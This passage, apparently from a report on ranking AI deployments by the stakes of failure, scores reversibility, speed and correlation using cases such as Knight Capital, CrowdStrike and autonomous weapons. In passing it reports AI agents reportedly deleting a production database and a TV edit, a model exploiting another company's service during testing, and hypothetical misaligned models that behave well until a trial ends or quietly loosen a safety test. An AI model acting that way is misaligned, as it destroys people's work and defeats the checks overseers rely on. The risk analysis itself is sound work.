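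Scoring reversibility from Railway's documentation would have led to the worst score, which would have been wrong. Early reports were not much more reliable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss".

Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. An AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series, *The Challenge*, a few weeks before its release, and the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the season, but they have to repeat months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributes this account to a Swedish newspaper's sources and notes that the broadcaster blames "the human factor" rather than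 AI. The backup failed in either case, so a scorer should count a backup only if somebody has recently restored data from it.

The next table scores three failures from 1 (easy to reverse) to 5 (impossible to reverse, or nearly so). The strike is a hypothetical one that hits the wrong building and kills several people. The corrupted successor is a new AI model that an earlier, misaligned model helped train and test.

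| Failure | Stopping the harm | Restoring the earlier state | Compensating the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's deleted database | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistaken strike | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Corrupted successor model | 4 | 3 | 5 |

PocketOS's owner could stop further deletions immediately by revoking the agent's access token. But the rental companies kept losing business until they got their records back, so stopping the harm depended partly on restoring the data. Compensation is fairly simple because the victims were paying customers with measurable losses.

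A strike is over as soon as the missile lands, so there is nothing left to interrupt unless the other side retaliates. Retaliation could raise the first score from 1 to 4 or 5. Nobody can bring back the dead, though a government can help their families by paying them.

The corrupted model has almost the opposite profile. The harm continues for as long as people use the model without knowing it is corrupted. Once they know, its developer can withdraw it and go back to an earlier version, but only if somebody can work out which version was the last clean one. The developer may also have to discard other models that learned from its output. If outsiders have copied the model, the score for restoring the earlier state rises to 5, because the developer can't recall the copies. Compensation gets the worst score because nobody may ever learn who lost what.

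Only the middle column should count towards reversibility. The time needed to stop a failure belongs under the criterion for noticing and correcting it. Compensation makes an outcome fairer, but it mostly moves the loss from the victim to whoever pays. For example, an insurer that pays for a burnt-down warehouse takes on the owner's financial loss but doesn't restore the building.

Anchors for reversibility could then be:

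1. People can restore everything within hours at almost no cost, using a method they have tested.
2. They can restore everything within weeks, at a cost well below the original harm.
3. They can restore nearly everything, but it takes months or costs about as much as the original harm.
4. They can restore only part of what they lost and must find substitutes for the rest.
5. They can't restore what matters most, as with deaths, published secrets or copies of a model in unknown hands.

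PocketOS scores 2 on this scale and the television series scores 3, even though an AI agent reportedly deleted files from a server in both cases.

### Why irreversibility deserves extra weight

A good severity score already reflects that permanent harm usually lasts longer than temporary harm, but environmental economics offers another reason to avoid irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions people make while uncertain, knowing they will learn more later. A developer who waits to build on a wilderness can still build if the land turns out to have little value as wilderness, but one who builds now cannot undo it if the land turns out to have been precious. Preserving the land therefore has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value.

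The same reasoning applies to an AI deployment that nobody can withdraw. Suppose it will bring either a gain of 30 or a loss of 20, in millions of dollars, at even odds. A trial would cost 2 and show in advance which it will be. The average results are:

- *Deploy now:* ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5
- *Run the trial, then deploy only if the news is good:* ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 − 2 = 13

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation gives going ahead a value of 5, which favours doing it. Waiting is worth 8 more because it avoids the bad outcome. This doesn't depend on risk aversion, since someone who cares only about the average outcome would also wait.

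If the company could withdraw the system after a bad start and lose only 4 instead of 20, deploying at once would be worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 4, which is also 13, so the company would gain nothing by waiting. The same system in the same role can therefore need a trial in one setting but not in another, depending only on whether people can undo its failures.

The extra weight depends on the company learning something from the trial. If it learned nothing, waiting would be worth only 5 − 2 = 3. If the trial has a probability *q* of revealing the outcome, waiting is worth 3 + 10*q*, which is better than deploying at once when *q* is above one in five. *q* would probably be that high for a trial of an AI system that schedules operating theatres, because most of its mistakes would turn up within weeks. It might not be for a trial of a scheming model, since the model could behave well until the trial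 ended. Irreversibility is still a serious problem in that case, but waiting is a poor remedy unless the developer finds a better test.

### Whether every harm is irreversible

Reversibility can't separate one setting from another if every harm counts as irreversible. One could object that every harm does, since nobody can give the car hirers back the morning they spent at a rental desk, and even a perfectly restored database was missing for three days.

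The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this objection in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He accepts that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. But people who worry about irreversible harm mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Sunstein gives two reasons to take such changes seriously. Keeping options open has value, as Arrow and Fisher argued, and people value some things, such as a species or a sacred place, in a way that no amount of money or substitute goods can match.

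His reply suggests a practical rule of describing a loss by what the victims cared about. The car hirers mostly got what they wanted when another car was available an hour later. The patients whose records the clinic's agent published cared about their privacy, which nobody can restore. People may still disagree about what victims care about, but the rule prevents a lost morning from scoring a 5.

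Sunstein also points out that precautions can be irreversible, since money spent on them may be gone for good. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose a hospital has an AI system that would detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, several hours earlier than its doctors do. Each month of further trials might lead to deaths that the system would have prevented, and those deaths would be as permanent as any that a faulty system caused. In the numerical example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from waiting exceeds 10. A ranking by stakes leaves out the benefits of deployment, so a 5 for reversibility is a reason to look for a way to undo the damage but not always a reason to wait.

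### The top of the scale

The severity table puts 100 deaths and eight billion deaths in the same row. This is good enough for comparing a pharmacy with a warehouse, but some settings require finer distinctions among the worst outcomes. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) provides them. It classifies risks by scope and severity and treats probability separately. Scope runs from one person to all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and a crushing harm either kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. The grid below leaves out the imperceptible column and uses AI failures as examples.

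| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | An agent loses one customer's booking | An infusion pump gives one patient a fatal dose |
| Local | A city can't take card payments for a day | A mistaken strike destroys a village |
| Global | Businesses worldwide lose their cloud services for a week | An engineered virus kills a quarter of humanity |
| Trans-generational (many generations) | A corrupted archive leaves gaps in a country's history for centuries | An AI-run police state lasts for several generations |
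| Pan-generational (nearly all future generations) | The last recordings of an extinct language are gone | Humanity dies out, or people permanently lose the power to govern themselves |

Bostrom reserves the term "existential risk" for the bottom right cell. It includes outcomes in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses any prospect of a good future, so it can cover the political losses that Apollo's dollar figures omit. A scorer can add the scope to any severity score of 5, writing "5, local" for the village and "5, pan-generational" for extinction. Scope here refers to the harm that a single copy of the system could start, so an agent in one biology laboratory could get the highest label even if nobody uses it anywhere else.

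People seriously disagree about how much weight the bottom right cell should get. Bostrom argues that it should get nearly all of the weight. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

Taken literally, this arithmetic would make the ranking unreliable. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that losing control of an email assistant leads to extinction, and counts extinction as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, including future people. The average harm of each failure is then 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶, or 10,000 lives, so the assistant ranks above a targeting system that kills 100 people every time it fails. Nobody can say whether the chance is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion,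 yet the ranking depends on it. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the average harm falls to 0.008 lives and the assistant ranks below the targeting system.

Some critics accept that future people matter but still reject the conclusion. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction makes it less valuable to prevent extinction now. If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises the average only to five, because the later risks remain. The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary, and the risk will fall to almost nothing once people have learned to manage powerful technology. Surviving this century would then be worth vastly more, but this reply depends on a forecast about the distant future.

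Apollo's logarithmic scale has the opposite bias. Extinction scores 100 and a $1.4 billion cyberattack scores 62, although extinction would be almost 400,000 times as costly by the study's own estimates. If an analyst averaged these scores with scores for other criteria, a setting with a real path to extinction could rank below one that is moderately bad in several ways.

It seems better to keep pan-generational harm out of the averages, apply a separate rule for it when combining the scores, and be strict about which settings get the label. Stix and colleagues' first filter would work well as a test for the label because it requires a causal account of how the outcome would happen. For a deployment setting, that account should start from what the system can access. An agent that can order custom DNA and direct laboratory robots would probably pass. The email assistant would fail unless someone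 could explain, step by step, how its mailbox access might lead to the end of humanity.

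## Scoring the speed of harm

The speed criterion scores the time to serious harm, measured from the start of a failure until the damage passes a stated threshold. The examples below use the online shop's threshold of a death, a serious injury, or losses above $10 million.

### Estimating the time

If the damage grows at a steady rate, the estimate is

*T = L + D / r*,

where *L* is any delay before the damage begins, *D* is the threshold and *r* is the rate of damage. Suppose an AI agent that pays a hospital chain's suppliers starts sending $50,000 an hour to the wrong accounts. With no delay, the losses reach $10 million after 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

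Other failures grow by chain reaction. An AI research assistant at a drug company might produce a flawed result that one team builds on, and then other teams build on that team's work. If the total damage doubles at regular intervals, the estimate becomes

*T = L + k × log₂(D / D₀)*,

where *k* is the doubling time and *D₀* is the damage at the start. If the flawed result wastes $20,000 of work at first and the total doubles every month, *D / D₀* is 500. Its base-2 logarithm is about 9, so serious harm takes nine months.

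A chain reaction can therefore be slow, but it is easy to underestimate. Halfway through the nine months, the drug company has lost only about $450,000, less than 5% of the threshold. It loses about half of the $10 million in the final month. The choice of threshold also matters less than for steady damage. Raising it to $100 million would make the hospital chain's estimate ten times longer but add only 3.3 months to the drug company's.

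Some failures can't reach the threshold. If the payment agent's account never holds more than $2 million and nobody tops it up, the setting should get the lowest score for speed. In other cases, the harm becomes unavoidable well before anyone is hurt. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, for example, so the clock should stop when it launches rather than when it lands.

### How long a failing system can run

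The best-developed argument about speed and loss of control comes from the study of weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) defines a system's *damage potential* as the damage it could do before a human operator can correct it. Damage potential depends on the time between the failure and the correction, and on the hazard of the task, which varies with where the system performs it. For example, a driverless car is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track. A steering wheel lowers its damage potential if the car is moving slowly and somebody is paying attention, but Scharre calls the wheel an illusion of control when the car is at motorway speed and the passenger is distracted.

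He compares four weapons that attack radars. They could all use the same sensor and targeting software, so the same mistake could make any of them attack a friendly or civilian object.

| Weapon | What a person approves | Time in the air | Damage if the targeting fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target |
| Harpy, a munition that circles and searches | A wide area | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy in the air |
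| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Each strike | Many hours | Probably one wrong target before the operator stops it |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The mission | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The comparison shows that the same software error can have very different consequences. But damage potential combines several things that a ranking should score separately. The Harpy has more damage potential than the HARM because it can search more widely and the operator may be unable to recall it. Yet its harm may well come later, since it might circle for two hours before hitting the wrong object, while a HARM may hit one within minutes. The speed score should include only the time until the harm. The hazard of the task mostly belongs under severity, and the time people need to step in has its own criterion.

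### Coupling and complexity

How a system's parts fit together partly determines whether a small fault stays small. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are nearly inevitable in some systems, looked at two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. It has *tight coupling* if one step leads to the next so quickly or rigidly that there is no slack, such as spare time, spare stock or another way to do the job.

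The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had both properties. In Scharre's retelling of Perrow's account, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A relief valve then opened to let out steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Automatic safety systems and operators had responded within 13 seconds, but nobody knew about either valve. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

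Tight coupling accounts for the 13 seconds, and complexity for most of the two hours and 20 minutes. Only coupling should affect the speed score, because complexity mainly lengthens the time people need to understand a failure, which is part of the correction time.

Coupling also depends more on the setting than on the AI. Suppose an agent that orders blood for a hospital cancels every delivery after a faulty update. Patients are safe for about a week if the hospital keeps a week's stock, but surgeons may run out of blood by the evening if it relies on deliveries twice a day.

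Not everyone accepts that accidents in such systems are inevitable. Scharre gives the example of the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme and has not since lost a submarine certified under it. He doubts that many other organisations could copy this. A ranking by stakes can use Perrow's idea of coupling without settling this dispute, which is mainly about how often accidents happen.

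### Cases at different speeds

Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost over $460 million in August 2012, is the clearest case of a fast financial failure. The US markets regulator, the SEC, found in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, which still held a defective function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when the customer orders had been filled. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven updated servers, which activated the old function on those as well.

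Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute, so at that rate the firm would have passed the $10 million threshold in just under a minute. The losses probably grew more slowly at first, because only one of the eight servers was faulty. The SEC also found that Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short, and "ultimately" lost the $460 million on them. The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, which is a better measure of how fast the firm was losing control.

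The best time to start the clock in this case is 9:30 on the morning of the failure, when the market opened and the router began to flood it. The fault had been on the eighth server since the technician missed it in late July, but starting then would make one of the fastest failures on record look slow. The earlier fault was a missed chance to prevent the failure. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them before the market opened. Those emails are relevant to how well the firm could notice problems.

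Physical harm can be faster still. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* describes an accident during a US Navy test in a California harbour on 23 June 2025 (the year is from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*). A support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of the harbour when an "inadvertent command" started the vessel's engine. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault caused the command, so this may not have been a loss of control.

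DefenseScoop doesn't report the time between the command and the capsizing, but the two boats were only a towline apart, so it was probably seconds. The accident technically didn't reach the threshold, because nobody was seriously hurt. But it makes more sense to score a near miss by how soon somebody could have died, and a captain thrown into the water can drown within minutes or hit his head immediately.

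A false nuclear warning would take a little longer to cause harm. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). It cites analysts' estimates that a president who wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed would have less than 10 minutes to assess the information and decide. Land-based missiles could then launch about two minutes after the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) notes that satellites detect a launch almost at once, but ground radars might confirm it only about 10 minutes later. The president might therefore decide before the radars could show that the warning was wrong.

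If a missile warning is false, the deadline exists only because people believe the warning. In 1980, a faulty computer chip led US commanders to tell the national security adviser that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming, and he was about to tell the president when the commanders realised their mistake. Some analysts want to end the option of a prompt launch because such pressure could start a war by accident. Others reply that a president can always wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Both sides have a point, but a scorer should assume the shorter time unless the people concerned have firmly committed to waiting.

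These cases suggest the following scale.

| Score | Time to serious harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Less than a minute | A drone boat under tow starts its engine |
| 4 | A minute to an hour | A false warning leads to a nuclear launch |
| 3 | An hour to a day | An agent cancels the blood deliveries of a hospital with little stock |
| 2 | A day to a month | An agent pays the wrong suppliers $50,000 an hour |
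| 1 | More than a month, or never | A flawed result spreads through a drug company's research |

Knight Capital falls on the line between scores of 4 and 5. Each boundary is 24 to 60 times longer than the next shorter one, so a rough estimate is usually enough to choose a score. The boundaries also correspond to who could help. Almost nobody can help within a minute, and only people already on duty can help within an hour. A day is long enough to call in a specialist, and a month is long enough for a regular audit.

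A setting that scores 1 for speed can still be unsafe. For example, a misaligned model that quietly loosens a safety test would score 1 because the damage comes so late.

### Fast models with slow effects

A model's computing speed is a poor guide to how fast it can cause harm. Suppose a lender uses a model that can assess 10,000 loan applications in a minute, but a manager releases the decisions once a week, on Friday afternoon. If the model starts approving the wrong people on Monday morning, those approvals don't affect the lender's money until Friday. As long as the model can't release decisions itself, the weekly release adds more than four days to *L*, and a faster computer would not shorten that delay.

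But this delay can also concentrate the harm. If all 10,000 decisions are wrong and each costs the lender $2,000, the Friday release loses $20 million at once. If the lender released 2,000 decisions a day, it would lose $4 million a day and pass the $10 million threshold halfway through Wednesday. Waiting until Friday gives people two more days to find the error, but if they miss it, they can't stop the release halfway. A manager who releases the decisions in batches of 1,000, with a check after each, would have both the extra time and the chance to stop partway.

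Slow or simple software can also cause harm quickly if it is directly connected to something dangerous. The drone boat needed only one command. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo probably wrote its answer in seconds, but the harm would have come only after an analyst wrote a report and officers prepared a boarding party. A scorer should therefore trace the whole path from the output to the damage and add up the delays along it.

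### Why people remove delays

Delays are expensive to maintain. Because of its weekly release, the lender loses customers every week to a rival that answers in a minute, and it benefits only in the rare week when something goes wrong. Even a manager who understands the danger may drop the delay if competitors have dropped theirs.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. An official report found that an automated program had completed a large sale in 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to the sale and to one another. Others dispute this explanation, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes more cautiously that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

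Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. These work partly because they apply to everyone, so no firm loses business by pausing. On one day in August 2015, exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them. Scharre points out that nobody can impose such a pause in a war. If one army lets its weapons react without waiting for approval, its opponent has a reason to do the same, and Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates before leaders can stop it. No such war has happened, but the incentive is easy to recognise. A setting should therefore also be scored again when a competitor changes its practice.

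### When slowness is the danger

The strongest case for removing a delay is missile defence. If rockets are seconds from a base, an operator who needs a minute to approve each shot may let them through. Scharre reported in 2016 that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that can fire without waiting for a person's approval, though a person can still stop them. He accepts that these systems have clear military value, and notes that countries use them in narrow circumstances, to defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against objects rather than people, with somebody close enough to disable the system by hand.

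The fast mode still carries risks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries fired in 11 engagements, and two of these shot down friendly aircraft and killed everyone on board. After the first of these shootdowns, the army kept the batteries on standby. Nine days later, an operator's screen showed an incoming missile that did not exist. The operator switched a battery to "ready", without knowing or remembering that it was in automatic mode, and it immediately fired and hit an American fighter.

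A missile defence system can do serious harm within seconds, either by firing at the wrong thing or by failing to fire. The setting should get a 5 for speed in both cases, but that score is not a reason to slow the system down. If the system fails to fire, the speed of the incoming missile determines how soon serious harm occurs, and adding a delay would only make matters worse. Engineers can limit the damage in other ways. For example, C-RAM, which protects US bases from rockets and mortars, automatically marks out a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person also confirms each target, but the zone itself adds no delay.

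## Scoring breadth and correlation

Breadth is how many copies, users or connected systems a failure can reach. Correlation is the tendency of separate deployments to fail together from a shared cause. An AI agent that settles payments between a country's banks has great breadth even if only one copy exists, since every bank depends on it. If each of the thousand pharmacies in the earlier example has a dosing agent, breadth is also great, but the harm also depends on how likely the agents are to fail together.

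Scorers should estimate breadth and correlation separately because different measures reduce them. The payment agent's breadth falls if it handles fewer banks. The pharmacies can lower the correlation without giving up any agents, for instance by installing updates on different days.

### The common-cause model

Engineers have long faced this problem with backups. If a pump fails one year in a hundred, two pumps should both fail only one year in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but a single flood could stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC, which regulates nuclear plants in the United States, has published guidance on grouping components that are likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have the same manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings.

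The simplest model divides each component's probability of failure, *p*, into two parts:

- *βp* comes from a cause that the whole group shares.
- *(1 − β)p* comes from causes that affect only that component.

*Beta Factor Model*, a page in the software company PTC's manual, states the model's main assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say the model is the usual choice in practice because IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, includes it.

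Even a small β can matter a lot. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives the example of two disks that back each other up, each with a failure rate of 0.017 a year and a β of 8%. The probability of losing both within a year is 0.0016. Ignoring the common cause would give 0.0003, about a fifth of the true figure.

The same model applies to the 1,000 pharmacies. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. In the first column below, the failures are independent. In the second, a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, so β is 0.1.

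| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | About 10 |
| Chance of more than 30 failures in a year | Less than one in ten million | About one in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year | Practically zero | One in 1,000 |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number of failures | About 110 units | About 1,090 units |

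In the last row, the average for independent failures is about 110, because the average of a squared number is its variance plus the square of its mean (9.9 + 100). With the shared cause, a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000² units of harm adds 1,000 to the average. The other years have about nine failures each and add roughly 90.

Almost all the extra harm comes from one very rare year, so a good track record is weak evidence about β. Someone who watched the pharmacies for 20 years would have a 98% chance of never seeing the shared failure. Even a β of 1% would nearly double the expected harm, to about 208 units, and nobody has the data to show that an AI system's β is lower than that.

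The square is an assumption, and a scorer should check whether it roughly holds. It is reasonable for pharmacies, because a patient who finds one closed can walk to the next, but not if all of them are closed. If each failure did the same harm regardless of the others, correlation would not change the average harm. Correlation can even reduce it. Suppose all 1,000 agents hold the same secret, and one leak does all the damage. A leak is almost certain every year if the agents fail independently, but happens in only one year in a hundred if they always fail together. The stakes of a leak are the same either way, so correlation shouldn't raise the score.

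### Shared causes to check

A scorer can rarely estimate β, but can list what the deployments have in common.

| Shared cause | How it could make the pharmacies' agents fail together |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Every copy misreads the same unusual prescription |
| Training data | Different models learned the same wrong dose from the same website |
| Update | A faulty release reaches every pharmacy overnight |
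| Supplier | One company hosts all the agents and misconfigures its servers |
| Instructions | Head office gives every agent the same ambiguous rule |
| Input feed | A national drug database lists milligrams as grams |
| Influence between agents | One agent hoards a drug, and the others react to the shortage by hoarding it too |

These causes differ in timing. A faulty update can stop every agent within an hour. A flaw in the weights may affect only the pharmacies that happen to receive the unusual prescription, unless an opponent sends it to all of them at once.

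A shared supplier is easy to overlook. In 2026, four AI developers were affected by problems at Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular had misconfigured a test environment so that models could reach the open internet. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI had also disclosed a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, Irregular said the breaches at these three companies and Google were all one issue.

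The four companies compete and train their own models, so a list of the models would have suggested four independent systems. The problem may be larger. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A pharmacy chain might try to avoid shared failures by buying models from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much such models differ. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

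When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture.

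Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since models with nothing else in common can pick the same tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. It tests 38 models on ten benchmarks and measures how similar their writing is by how much space a compression program saves when it stores two models' answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors and the least similar scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, but some remain.

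Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

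Two models with the same error rate *p* and error correlation *ρ* have a simple relationship. If one of them is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

*p + ρ(1 − p)*.

For the three leading models, with *p* at about 0.08, the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is wrong is roughly 60%. The study's five smaller models were wrong about 34% of the time and had a correlation of 0.20, which gives 47%. The leading models are still safer overall, because a pair of them is wrong together on about 5% of questions, compared with 16% for the smaller models. But a ranking by stakes assumes that one system has already failed, and then a leading model is a less reliable backup for another leading model than a smaller model is for another smaller model.

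Shared errors also reduce the value of a vote. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

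A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the votes didn't show which one. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

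Diversity still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vote among three versions of agent-written software cut average failures from roughly 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

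The developer's name is a poor guide to which combinations will work. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) predicted that a checker from Google's Gemma family would share fewer errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family, but found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen model's. The comparison covered only a few models, but it is a good reason to test a backup on the main system's known mistakes.

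All these studies measure wrong answers to questions, which are different from loss of control. Two models can recommend the same wrong dose without both being likely to ignore an order to stop. The studies also gave every model the same questions, whereas 1,000 pharmacies see different prescriptions each day. The results are therefore strong evidence that different models share weaknesses, but weak evidence about how often those weaknesses would make them fail at the same time.

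### Why organisations choose the same system

The usual worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on one algorithm, comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that relying on one algorithm can do harm even when no shared failure occurs. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters, whose judgements are independent, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

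In a simplified example, two firms are hiring and one candidate is outstanding. Each firm's recruiters rank that person first half the time, and their mistakes are scattered among many other candidates. The algorithm ranks the person first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If both firms rely on recruiters, the chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate is 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%. If both use the algorithm, one hires its first choice and the other its second, so the chance is 60% + 12%, or 72%.

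Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 36% chance of getting the outstanding candidate with the algorithm and 35% with its recruiters. If the rival uses recruiters, the chances are 45% and 37.5%. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and together they hire slightly worse than when both used recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, this always happens at some level of accuracy, but they don't claim that it happens at every level. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the best candidate first 80% of the time would beat the recruiters even if both firms used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

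Kim and colleagues found both drawbacks and benefits when they simulated hiring with real CVs and language models. With 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even though each firm picked its model at random. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. But in a fuller simulation where firms filled their vacancies, applicants got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model, because those who got offers had more to choose from. Firms did best with the latest models, although these agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did.

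Although a mediocre hire is not a loss of control, the argument explains how correlation can increase even when every organisation chooses sensibly. If the pharmacies use a dozen systems today and one is clearly the best, most pharmacies may have switched to it in two years, and today's correlation score would then be too low.

### A quick withdrawal and a slow recovery

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was one of the largest common-cause failures on record. The company's software checks customers' computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released an update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The software was written to take 20 pieces of information, but the update supplied 21, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

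Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had. Someone had to apply the recommended workaround by hand on each machine unless the organisation's administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July.

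Many computers came back within hours, but others took much longer. On the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the previous week's. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports about 99% for 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the affected ones probably recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

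Cautious customers could choose to run a version of CrowdStrike's main software that was one or two releases old, but that choice did not cover this kind of update, which reached them through a separate channel. A scorer should therefore ask about every route a supplier can use to change a system, including small configuration files. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages and given customers more control over them.

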